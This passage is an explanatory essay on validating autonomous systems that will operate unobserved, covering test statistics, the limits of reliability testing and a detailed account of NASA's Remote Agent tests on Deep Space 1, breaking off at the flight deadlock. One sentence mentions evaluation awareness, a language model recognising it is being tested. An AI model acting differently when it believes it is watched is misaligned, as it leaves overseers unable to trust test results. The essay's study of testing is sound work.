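# Validating autonomous systems before deployment when they will operate out of sight

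## Why tests are scarce for systems that will work unobserved

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that decide for themselves how to reach a goal people have given them. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) lists three characteristics on which specialists roughly agree: independent decisions, limited human intervention, and a complex and unpredictable environment. Some of these systems work where nobody can watch them closely or step in, such as spacecraft far from Earth, rovers on other planets, submarines under ice shelves, and software agents that run unattended for hours on computer networks.

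Developers of such a system have to judge from tests how it will behave once it is out of reach. Engineers call this verification and validation. It has a long history in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight, and developers of AI agents now face a version of the same problem. The tests are few and expensive, and they never match the real setting exactly. A modest number of successful trials also supports a much weaker claim than most people would guess.

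### The terms, applied to a probe

To enter orbit, a probe bound for a distant moon might have to fire its engine behind the moon, where radio cannot reach it. Including the wait for a free antenna on Earth, it would be out of contact for ten hours. During that time, the onboard software would point the craft, start and stop the engine, check for faults and decide how to respond.

Verification means checking that the probe meets its written requirements, for instance that the engine stops within a tenth of a second of the command. Validation means checking that the probe does what the mission needs in the place where it will work, which here means reaching a usable orbit. A probe that passes verification can still fail validation. For example, if dust near the moon dazzles the camera that tracks the stars, and nobody wrote a requirement about dust, the software can meet every requirement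 and still lose the craft.

A behavioural test runs the system and judges what it does, not how its engineers built it. Engineers use a set of such runs to compute behavioural metrics, such as the share of simulated arrivals that end outside the target orbit or the pointing error in degrees. The test oracle determines whether each run went well. It may be a formula (final orbit within five kilometres of the target), a second program, or an engineer reading logs. In a closed-loop test, the probe's actions change the situation it meets next, so a badly aimed burn puts it on a different course with different sensor readings. Spacecraft teams have often replayed recorded data instead. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, object that replay shows whether the code runs on the flight computer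 but not where its decisions lead.

Coverage is how much of the range of possible situations the tests exercise. Fidelity is how closely the simulator or test rig matches the real craft and its surroundings. The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which engineers have designed and validated the probe. It may include some off-nominal conditions, which are departures from the expected course of events, such as a dead thruster. Every claim about reliability needs to specify an operating envelope because, as *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) states, "No system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions." *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) adds that an argument for a system's safety holds only in its intended context and may no longer hold if that context changes.

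### Where the tests run short

The moon's environment cannot be recreated on the ground. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) lists radiation, gravity and dust among the conditions that no laboratory fully replicates. Testing in orbit is expensive, and a mistake there can do more harm than the loss of the craft, since one collision can scatter debris that causes others. Few organisations will fly a prototype just to see what it does. *Using simulation*, a University of York guide to assuring space systems, explains that a spacecraft has to be effectively complete before launch, but the stimuli that would test it fully are available only afterwards.

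Simulation makes up for some of the missing tests, but a simulator includes only what its builders thought to put in. The dust in the example is easy to add once somebody has thought of it. Leahy and colleagues stress the "unknown unknowns" that no one can model because no one has anticipated them.

More faithful test rigs help, but there are never many of them. Engineers usually begin with a simulation that runs wholly on ordinary computers, then connect the real flight processor to it, then add real sensors and actuators. Sometimes they go on to use robot arms or near-frictionless air bearings that imitate the craft's motion. A desktop simulation may cover the ten-hour blackout in seconds. Real hardware takes the full ten hours, so 59 arrivals on a single rig would take almost 25 days of continuous running. Before one satellite experiment, Hobbs and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of simple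 simulations but only ten tests with the flight processor and eight with further flight hardware.

There are also too many possible situations to test them all. Suppose the probe has 30 components that can fail, and consider only cases in which two of them fail, each in any one of the 600 minutes of the blackout. That makes about 157 million cases. A simulator that ran one per second would take five years to run them all, and this leaves out third faults, partial faults, and differences in the probe's speed or position. Leahy and colleagues conclude that the variety of situations rules out exhaustive testing as the main way of verifying autonomous systems. Engineers therefore have to test a sample and decide which situations to draw it from.

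Even with a perfect simulator, it would be hard to specify the oracle, which decides whether the system's behaviour passes a test. When a system follows a fixed sequence of commands, correct behaviour means executing that sequence. An autonomous probe that loses a thruster halfway through a burn might continue on the others, stop and try again a day later, or give up the orbit to save the craft, and reasonable engineers could disagree about which was right. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect a human decision-maker to do something "reasonable", and that turning this expectation into requirements is very hard. A loose oracle will pass bad decisions, but making it strict will fail good ones that nobody foresaw, and the team will then spend its time repairing behaviour that was fine.

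In many industries, makers compensate for weak testing before release by examining products that fail and improving the next version. Distance makes this harder. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) counts scarce and delayed outside help, both for repairs and for critical decisions, among the defining difficulties of autonomous systems. Operators can often send new software to a spacecraft that is still in contact. But if a probe passes behind the moon and is never heard from again, they have no wreckage to examine, perhaps no telemetry from the last ten hours, and several explanations that fit equally well.

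These obstacles reinforce one another. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) call the result a "trust gap": engineers have tested the systems too little to trust them, and mission owners trust them too little to allow many tests. NASA's Remote Agent software, the first case discussed below, controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for a time in 1999. Frost (2011), in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space*, recalled that specialists had expected this kind of autonomy to become widespread soon. Yet in 2026 Hobbs and colleagues still described the trust gap as the fundamental barrier to adoption.

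### What a clean record proves

Suppose the team runs n simulated arrivals and none fails. Suppose also that the runs are independent and that the probe has the same unknown probability p of failing in each. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)^n. A probe that failed half the time would almost never produce 59 clean runs, and a probe that failed once in a million would nearly always do so. The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty, and to treat every larger value as ruled out. That value solves

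(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table gives exact bounds and the chance that a mediocre probe, whose true failure rate is 1 in 50 arrivals, would pass the same tests without a failure.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure probability | Chance that a probe failing 1 time in 50 passes them all |
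|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 85% |
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 59 | 5% | 30% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically zero |

At 95% confidence, 59 clean runs support the claim that the probe's failure probability is below 5%, but no stronger claim. The true probability may be far lower. The 95% means that a team using this procedure on probes with a failure probability of 5% or more would wrongly accept at most one in twenty. It does not mean that this probe's failure probability has a 95% chance of being below 5%. If one run fails, the team needs 93 runs in total to make the same claim.

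For a system that works continuously, hours replace runs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p. Its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly 1 − exp(−Kpt). Writing "rate" for Kp, the number of failures to expect per hour, this becomes

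chance of failure = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

After T hours without failure, the same 5% convention puts an upper limit of about 3/T on the failure rate. A thousand hours without failure therefore limit the rate to 0.003 per hour and the chance of failing during a ten-hour blackout to about 3%, which may be good enough. But if the probe also had to travel through space for six months (about 4,400 hours) without contact, the same record would be consistent with almost certain failure.

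All of this assumes that the runs are independent and the oracle is right, and these assumptions are often false. Runs are not independent if they are near-copies of one another. A deterministic program that meets the same scenario 59 times has been tested only once. If the oracle overlooks half of the failures, 59 clean runs support only the claim that the failure rate is below 10%.

The most important assumption for unobserved systems is that test conditions match conditions of use. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) required test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and warned that no one knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Say one arrival in ten involves something the simulator lacks, such as dust. The 5% limit on failure from 59 clean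 runs then applies only to the other nine-tenths, so the worst-case failure rate overall is 0.9 × 5% plus the whole of the missing tenth, or 14.5%. A million more runs would bring it down to 10% and no lower. In reality the position is worse, because nobody knows how large the missing share is. Language models can also break the assumption through evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

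### Failure rates too low to test for

The standard arguments on the limits of testing come from two papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini. Both pairs considered requirements like the one for civil airliners, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. That requirement is less extreme than it looks, because by Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

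Butler and Finelli first treat software as a black box, so testers see only its inputs and outputs. In their example, the probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, so the mean time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. Testers would expect to wait over 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The rule of three gives an even longer test, about 3.4 million copy-years without a failure.

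Butler and Finelli then consider possible ways around this problem. One is to use a reliability growth model. Programs usually fail less often as programmers remove bugs, and the model extends that trend to predict the latest version's failure rate. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 after programmers removed six bugs. Extending the trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the 23rd alone would take around 340,000 years of testing to find. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the trend would hold far beyond the data.

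Another way to shorten testing is to run it faster than real time. In theory, this suits a system that receives few inputs, such as a probe that makes only a handful of large decisions. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. But slow systems usually do more work on each input, and somebody must also judge every answer, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than producing it. I would not expect faster testing to save this time for autonomous decisions, where the oracle is already the weak point.

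Having three teams write the program separately and letting the three versions vote does not make up for scarce tests, because the versions can't be assumed to fail independently. If they did, and each failed once in a million executions, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when an experiment by Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more frequent than they would be if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason: some inputs are hard, so an input that one version fails on is more likely to make another fail. More testing can't establish independence at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli calculate that versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably run for a century without a joint failure, so testers would take them for independent.

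Few uncrewed missions need the one-in-a-billion failure probability expected of airliners, but the arithmetic in these papers makes testing hard for the probe even at a much looser target. To support a claim of "below 1%" on the full hardware rig, the team needs 299 clean arrivals, which takes four months of continuous running with no failures and no software changes. Fast simulations could produce that many arrivals in an afternoon, but it would then be uncertain how closely they match reality.

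### Adding what engineers already know

Before engineers test a probe, they already know how they designed it, which parts have flown before, and what they have proved about the code. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results. They write down their belief about the failure rate before the tests (the prior), then update it based on the results.

Littlewood and Strigini accept the method and use it to show how much the prior has to carry. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is, in their model,

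((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a,

where a and b encode the prior belief. The case a = 1 is the easiest to read, because b then acts like hours of clean running that the team had in hand before the tests began. With no such credit, b is zero, and the formula gives an even chance that the system will run as long again as it has already run. A thousand clean hours buy a 50:50 expectation of a thousand more. If the team wants the even-odds point to lie at a million hours and can afford a thousand hours of testing, b has to be 999,000. Nearly all of the final confidence was there at the start.

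So much credit could come from a good record with the same development method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give six-sevenths, which leaves one chance in seven that the new system falls short. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones in every way that matters, and Littlewood and Strigini could find no convincing measure of that resemblance. Credit could also come from mathematical proof, but a proof applies to a formal description of the software and its environment, and that description may omit the dust, just as the simulator did. Littlewood and Strigini judged that combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence only modestly.

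Engineers can rarely justify a complete prior distribution for a system's failure probability, but they may be able to justify a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the probability is below one in a thousand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method that works from such partial statements. The assessor considers every prior consistent with the statement, updates each one on the test results, and reports the most pessimistic result. The more the assessor can justify before testing, the closer this result comes to the ordinary Bayesian one.

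*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for runs that depend on one another, and shows that when the prior evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can lower a conservative assessor's confidence. Failure-free runs rule out a very unreliable system but may leave open the possibility of one that falls just short of the target, and a sufficiently pessimistic assessor gives that possibility more and more weight. The practical advice is to gather enough evidence about the design before starting operational tests, which may otherwise be futile.

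So the reply needs evidence that exists before the test, that relates to this system and not only to good practice in general, and that someone is willing to state as a number. Each of these requirements involves expert judgement. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) think such judgement is inevitable, because much of the uncertainty is about what the experts know rather than about chance. Their method makes the judgement visible but cannot ensure that it is correct.

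Researchers still disagree about how pessimistic to be. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after about twenty years and held to their basic message, but objected that some readers had wrongly credited them with a universal numerical limit. What a team can show depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Cheap computing had also made very long simulated tests feasible since 1993, so they thought the doubt had shifted from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted, which seems right for the probe as well.

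Regulators have mostly worked around the problem. The aviation software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method of estimating them was reliable enough. In their critical paraphrase, the authorities require a very low failure probability, nobody can prove that software achieves it, and so the authorities accept some other, insufficient method. British nuclear guidelines instead barred assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its makers claimed, and plants had to reach their safety targets with separate protective equipment.

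### Testing changes the system

Every formula so far applies to one fixed system, but engineers test largely to learn what to change. Suppose the fortieth simulated arrival fails because the software waited too long after losing its star camera, so the team shortens the wait. Validation is most useful when it informs the design in this way. But the 39 successful runs tested the old program, and if the software is treated strictly as a black box, none of them count as tests of the new one.

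Littlewood and Strigini defend the strict reading for safety-critical software, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse that fault might be. Even a change to one number could do harm, since the shorter wait might make the probe abandon a camera that was about to recover. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident of a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time. Space engineers follow a similar rule in formal qualification, which demonstrates that a design meets its requirements under the expected conditions. Hobbs and colleagues (2022) report from NASA's handbook that a team qualifies a design once, however many units it builds, but only as long as the design stays the same.

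Successive repairs also improve reliability less and less, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Eventually, a repair is as likely to do harm as good.

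A subtler loss occurs when the team reruns the same forty scenarios after the repair and all of them pass. The engineers have fitted the software to those scenarios, at least a little, so the scenarios are no longer a fair sample of the conditions it may meet on the moon, and the team needs new ones for the count.

Before testing begins, engineers can design a system so that later changes affect only part of it, which keeps some of the earlier evidence valid. Littlewood and Strigini recommend small steps from trusted designs, simple interactions between parts, and safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. In the probe, a small independent program might have the sole job of stopping the engine if the burn runs too long. This is an example of runtime assurance, in which a mechanism watches the system in operation and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Tests of that small program remain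 valid when the team rewrites the planning software, provided the two really are separate.

Controllers trained by trial and error in simulation make validation harder. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) describe the usual cycle, in which the controller fails on more realistic equipment and the team uses the failure to find what the simulation lacked, improves the simulation, and retrains the controller. Retraining can alter the controller's whole neural network, so engineers can't be sure that earlier test results still apply to any part of it.

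For future missions, Hobbs and colleagues recommend rapid changes in the simplest simulation, a focused round of tests on the flight processor, and hardware tests only for high-risk scenarios or final designs. That is a sensible way to use a small budget, but finding failure modes (the ways the system can fail) and estimating a failure rate require different hardware runs. Runs that engineers choose for their danger are good at exposing failure modes, but they are not a representative sample of arrivals, so the rule of three cannot be used to estimate the mission's failure rate from them. Runs drawn at random from the expected conditions do support an estimate, but eight runs without a failure only put the upper limit at 31%.

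## Testing the Remote Agent, the software that ran a spacecraft in 1999

NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine, a system that navigated by photographs of asteroids, and the Remote Agent, an artificial-intelligence program that could run the spacecraft from a short list of goals. The Remote Agent took control twice in one week of May 1999. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that it met all its validation objectives, although a deadlock cut the first run short.

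Controllers on Earth could follow most of the experiment and stop it. But the Remote Agent made its decisions without them, and they had no contact with the probe while it photographed asteroids. Before giving the software control of the spacecraft, the project's managers needed some reason to trust the decisions it would make.

### From goals to commands

Operators normally control a spacecraft with a timed list of commands, which they check against the craft's operating rules before sending. The Remote Agent received goals instead, such as spending an hour a day on navigation pictures or running the ion engine for at most twelve hours. Its three main parts were a planner, an executive and a fault-diagnosis module.

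The planner turned goals into a schedule. For the navigation goal, it queried the navigation software for suitable asteroids, scheduled the pictures, and added the turns that would point the camera at each target (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*). It worked from a domain model, a description of what the spacecraft can do and the rules its activities must follow. One rule allowed the engine to thrust only while the craft held a constant heading, with the engine on standby immediately before and after. A plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

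The executive carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands and checking that they took effect. The diagnosis module, Livingstone, compared those commands with sensor readings to work out the condition of each component. If the executive switched on the camera and the sensors showed no current, for example, Livingstone would search for the most likely combination of faults that fit the readings, then suggest a repair, such as sending the command again. If no repair worked, the executive would drop the plan, put the spacecraft on standby, and request a new plan that didn't use the camera.

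When people write a command sequence on the ground, they can test it before sending it. The Remote Agent's planner wrote its sequences in flight, sometimes in response to a fault, and the spacecraft executed them without human review. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, put the number of possible inputs and outputs in the billions. Teams can try to test every path through traditional flight software, but Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, ruled this out for the Remote Agent before the flight. They proposed testing a selection of scenarios and checking the models separately.

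Smith and colleagues (2000) tested the planner on a sample of situations to see whether it produced plans that broke a requirement or failed to produce any plan within the time limit. A proof that the domain model permitted only correct plans would have been better. They thought such a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning no procedure could settle every case.

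### Many cheap runs and a few accurate ones

The team started with the scenarios it expected to fly. In a 12-hour scenario, the executive would carry out a plan the team had prepared on the ground. A six-day scenario added onboard planning, the ion engine, and simulated faults, including a camera switch stuck on and a thruster valve stuck closed. Testers then varied these scenarios by changing the goals, the timing of the faults, or the responses of the spacecraft's other software.

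The table, based on figures from Bernard and colleagues, shows how they divided the formal tests among the rigs.

| Rig | What it contained | Speed relative to the spacecraft | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | The team's own simple simulators | 35 times | about 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| Babybeds and Radbed | The same simulators, with a flight-type processor on the Radbed | 7 times (Babybeds), equal (Radbed) | over 300, repeated for six releases |
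| Papabed | Flight-type processor and the project's official simulators | equal | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | Spare flight hardware as well | equal | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Spare flight hardware as well | equal | 2, on the final release |

The simple simulators could also skip idle periods, so the six-day scenario finished in under an hour. The accurate rigs could not, and other teams on the project needed them too. On the Hotbench, the Remote Agent team ran only ten tests in four weeks. The best rigs also became available late. According to the *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Report*, the Remote Agent was ready to run on the Hotbench in March 1999 and on the Deep Space 1 testbed in April, a month before the flight.

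Nayak and colleagues had reason to expect that results from the less realistic rigs would carry over, because the Remote Agent commanded and monitored the spacecraft through fixed software interfaces that were identical on every rig. The range of possible responses was also the same, and only their realism improved on the better rigs. The team could therefore test a wide range of faults on the Babybeds, try the six most likely or most damaging ones on the Papabed, and reserve the best hardware for the expected course of events and a few safety and timing tests.

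The six fault tests on the Papabed found no bugs, which Nayak and colleagues attribute to thorough testing on the cheap rigs. That is probably part of the explanation, but developers had also repaired many problems before formal testing began, while using the accurate rigs to fit the Remote Agent to the flight software. Bernard and colleagues report that faults in the executive's model tended to appear each time the software moved to a more accurate rig. People filed 91 problem reports from January to April 1999, after work with the real flight software had started in earnest. So the interfaces carried over to the more accurate rigs well enough for planning and diagnosis, but less well for the executive, which depended on exactly how the flight software behaved.

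The total number of bugs found during the campaign is unclear because published counts differ. Nayak and colleagues report that the team found and resolved over 800 in six months. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give 100 to 200 over 18 months for the low-fidelity rigs. Bernard and colleagues count 580 problem reports over two years, 233 of them about the planner, and a few of these were only reminders or requests. None of these papers explains the differences. Developers often fixed bugs without reporting them, which might explain why the count of bugs exceeds the count of reports. The lowest figure is harder to explain, since the planner's testers alone listed 193 defects. Anyone fitting a reliability growth model to the Remote Agent would first have to find out what each total included.

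### Limiting the damage an error could do

The engineers made it possible to shut down the Remote Agent completely with one command, which either ground controllers or the spacecraft's own fault-protection software could send. This simple form of runtime assurance reduced the amount of testing needed. Nayak and colleagues reasoned that the Remote Agent could then endanger the spacecraft only by using too much memory, processor time or radio bandwidth, or by issuing improper commands.

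The testers checked for the first danger by having the Remote Agent run a script that deliberately used up those resources. To guard against improper commands, the spacecraft's subsystem engineers read records of the expected scenarios, and a program checked the commands against the flight rules. The engineers read only records of runs that went roughly to plan, so their review was weaker evidence about commands issued after an unusual fault.

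The Remote Agent had a slightly lower threshold for reacting to real faults in flight than the fault-protection software. If the Remote Agent did not resolve a fault quickly enough, the fault-protection software would shut it down and handle the fault. These safeguards help explain why the project could accept the Remote Agent on the evidence it had. Havelund and colleagues note that, because it was an experiment, it did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. But the shutdown command could help only if a person or the onboard software noticed the problem, and only the software could have done so while the probe was photographing asteroids.

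### Deciding whether a plan was right

Testers could not check hundreds of plans by hand, so they used two automated oracles. One checked whether the planner had finished in time. The other loaded the finished plan into a database and tested it against requirements written in formal logic. A typical requirement was that if the plan contained activity A, it must also contain activity B, with a specified relation between their times.

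The team wrote a separate, smaller set of requirements for the second oracle, because requirements taken straight from the domain model would have repeated any errors in it. Spacecraft experts checked an English version of this set. Smith and colleagues (2000) acknowledge that the experts might still have overlooked a requirement and that the English might not have matched the logic. The testers also translated the domain model's own rules into logic and checked plans against them, which showed whether the planning program followed the domain model but not whether the model was correct.

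The oracles flagged failures but did not identify their causes. If the planner ran out of time in fifty cases, the cause might be one bug or fifty, and an analyst had to compare records of the planner's search to find out.

### Choosing 289 cases out of billions

The testers described the planner's situation with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the camera's condition, the number of asteroids to photograph and the duration of turns. They picked a few values for each, either by using engineers' intuition about where behaviour might change or by taking a high, a middle and a low value. These values allow about 30 billion combinations, including those that operating rules would exclude.

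The testers used two methods to pick cases. As an illustration, an invented planner might have three parameters: the engine's warm-up time (10, 20 or 30 minutes), the time needed to turn from the engine's heading to the first asteroid (10, 20 or 30 minutes), and the time left before the camera session (40, 50 or 60 minutes). These values give 27 combinations.

All-values selection starts from a case known to work, such as a 10-minute warm-up, a 10-minute turn and 60 minutes left. Each further case changes one parameter until every value has appeared, which takes seven cases. If one fails, the changed value must be involved, so the cause is easy to find.

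All-pairs selection combines every value of each parameter with every value of every other parameter in at least one test. Nine tests are enough here. Each cell in the grid below is one test, and the number in it is the time left before the camera session.

| | 10-minute turn | 20-minute turn | 30-minute turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10-minute warm-up** | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| **20-minute warm-up** | 60 | 40 | 50 |
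| **30-minute warm-up** | 40 | 50 | 60 |

These nine tests will expose any bug that a particular pair of the chosen values always triggers, such as a long warm-up with a long turn. This approach reduces testing much more for larger problems, because the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A few hundred cases can cover all pairs among 80 parameters. But when an all-pairs case fails, several values differ from the baseline at once, and it can be hard to tell which ones caused the failure. The Remote Agent testers therefore ran both sets, and used failures in the all-values cases to diagnose failures in the all-pairs cases.

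The full planner suite had 289 cases, according to Smith and colleagues (2000). The sets they list (126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 for the interfaces) add up to only 267, and the paper does not account for the rest. One round of testing took about six work-weeks. Updating and debugging the cases and test tools took three weeks, largely because developers kept changing the planner's inputs, sometimes without telling the testers. Reviewing the results took another week and a half. Running the cases took only a tenth of a week, so faster computers would hardly have increased the number of tests.

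### What the planner tests found

Smith and colleagues (2000) sorted the planner's known defects by how the team had found them. The last column covers defects found through interface tests or incidentally during development.

| Kind of defect | Found by all-values tests | Further defects found by all-pairs tests | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan within the time limit | 20 | 12 | 1 |
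| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Together, the all-values and all-pairs tests found 88% of the defects in the first two rows, but only about half of those in the last two. The table includes only defects that were eventually found, so the tests' true detection rate for the planner could be lower.

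All-pairs testing added about a quarter to the all-values total. Smith and colleagues (2000) infer that testing every combination of three values would add still less, and that returns probably diminish quickly. The totals support this, but the first row fits less well. All-pairs testing raised the number of failures to produce a plan in time from 20 to 32, an increase of 60%. A planner usually runs out of time because several constraints interact, so tests that change one thing at a time are poor at triggering this failure.

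One bug of this kind depended on three continuous quantities at once: the time the ion engine took to start, the time until the next session of navigation pictures, and the time needed to turn from the engine's heading to the first asteroid. The systematic tests missed it, and the team found it by luck while integrating the software.

Suppose the invented planner gets stuck whenever the warm-up and the turn together take longer than the time left before the camera session. This happens in four of the 27 combinations, such as a 30-minute warm-up and a 30-minute turn with 50 minutes left. All seven all-values cases pass, and so do all nine cases in the grid. Another set of nine, equally valid as an all-pairs set, might include a 30-minute warm-up and a 30-minute turn with 40 minutes left, which would reveal the bug. All-pairs testing may therefore find a bug that involves three parameters,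 but it is not guaranteed to. With continuous quantities, a miss is more likely, since the dangerous combinations may fall between the values the tester picked.

Nayak and colleagues observe that an equation relating the three quantities would have defined the dangerous region precisely. Someone who studied the domain model could have derived that equation and placed tests on either side of it. But the test generator treated the planner as a black box and did not use the model's structure.

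### From fixing bugs to avoiding them

During 1998, the team usually fixed the bugs it found. The repaired software had to complete a set of reference scenarios on all the available rigs before a fix could enter a release. Much of the work on the planner's domain model in this period was meant to help the planner find plans faster and had little to do with new knowledge about the spacecraft.

From January 1999, a change control board of senior project members had to approve each repair, examining the exact lines of code and voting. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests. Nayak and colleagues describe a steady rise in the rejection rate, with 8 of the last 20 requests and 6 of the last 10 rejected. That means the board rejected 10 of the first 46 requests and 2 of the next 10, so most of the increase seems to have come in the last 10.

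By then there was no time to repeat the earlier tests on the slow rigs after every repair, so the board could either fly a repaired program with little evidence behind it, or fly the old one and restrict the scenario so that the known bug would not arise. It often chose the old program. Littlewood and Strigini recommended this kind of caution about repairs, but it narrowed the software's operating envelope.

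The envelope then changed. In March 1999, the project told the team to keep the camera on, because of concerns about temperature, and to run the ion engine for only about 12 hours, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The six-day scenario switched the camera off three times and ran the engine for about four days, so the team replaced it with a two-day version two months before the flight.

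The planner tests had concentrated on variations of the 12-hour and six-day scenarios. Smith and colleagues (2000) defend this as a reasonable use of few tests when the baseline changes slowly, but it gave very low confidence that the planner would handle other sets of goals. The six-day schedule had gaps between activities, so the planner could usually add another without disturbing the rest. The two-day schedule had no gaps, so an early choice often left no room for a later activity. The planner then had to backtrack, undoing its most recent choices first, and it could run out of time before it reached the choice that had caused the problem.

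The published accounts differ on how much the new scenario mattered. Smith and colleagues (2000) write that it fortunately exposed no new bugs, but later in the same paper they say it caused new failures to produce a plan in time. Nayak and colleagues say it revealed additional brittleness in the planner's search. The account in which the scenario caused trouble is more convincing, because the testers' own table counts such failures as defects, and they leave a spacecraft waiting for a plan whether or not they are called bugs. Smith and colleagues may have used "bug" to mean only a mistake in the program, since the planner was following its instructions when it ran out of time.

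Besides the change of scenario, another cause was that the tests had assumed turns took at most 20 minutes, while some real turns took over an hour. In all, 22 planner problems reached the change board in 1999, and in most of them the planner failed to find a plan in time.

Broader tests could have given earlier warning. Smith and colleagues (2000) calculated that about 140 parameters would describe any set of goals with up to three of each type, and that an all-pairs suite with three values per parameter would need 175 cases, fewer than the team ran on its two baselines. But many of the generated goal sets would be impossible to achieve, and testers would need a way to discard them to avoid wasting time on failures the planner did not cause. The suite would also have the same weakness with interactions among three or more quantities.

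### 88 tests at chosen moments

With the flight approaching, the team could not rebuild the test suite around the two-day scenario, so it concentrated on varying when a fault might force the planner to make a new plan. The engineers arranged the scenario so that the harmful interactions they knew of should not occur, no matter when the planner had to replan. They then tested whether any of those interactions still occurred.

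The testers used their knowledge of the domain model to find the times at which the plan's structure would change, for instance because an activity no longer fitted before the next one. They found 25 of these boundary times and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. Bernard and colleagues count each of the 172,800 seconds in two days as a possible start time, so the tests covered about one in 2,000.

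The tests uncovered two new bugs. The analysis also showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times, or about 14 minutes out of the two days. The team prepared procedures for continuing the experiment if a new plan was needed in one of those gaps. If the testers had picked 88 start times at random, they would have had a 64% chance of missing all the gaps. Boundary tests did better because the engineers understood the model. If they had overlooked a boundary, they might have placed no test near it. The method also suited the end of the project, when the model and its boundaries were no longer changing.

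In flight, the planner's search soon diverged from the one the team had seen on the ground, which alarmed them. The cause was a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the Papabed, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. Nayak and colleagues took this as a sign that the planner was robust to late changes, but the incident also showed that the Papabed had not matched the spacecraft in a detail that affected planning.

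The tests gave the flight managers enough confidence to approve the planner, and it showed no faults during the experiment. But a few good plans are weak statistical evidence of reliability, and the testers had no coverage measure designed for planners. Smith and colleagues (2000) thought their tests had probably left gaps, and admitted that they had "no objective measure of the delivered reliability".

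## The deadlock that thousands of ground runs missed

Bernard and colleagues report that, before the flight, the spacecraft team was less comfortable with the planner than with the rest of the Remote Agent. The planner worked throughout the experiment, but the executive, which carried out the plans, stopped partway through the first run because of a timing fault that had never appeared on the ground.

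### An engine that stayed on

The project had reserved three weeks for the experiment. A spacecraft fault on 6 May 1999 took about a week to clear up, and managers wanted the last week to prepare for the asteroid encounter. That left one week, so they skipped the 12-hour scenario, which they had planned as a confidence builder, and started with the two-day one.

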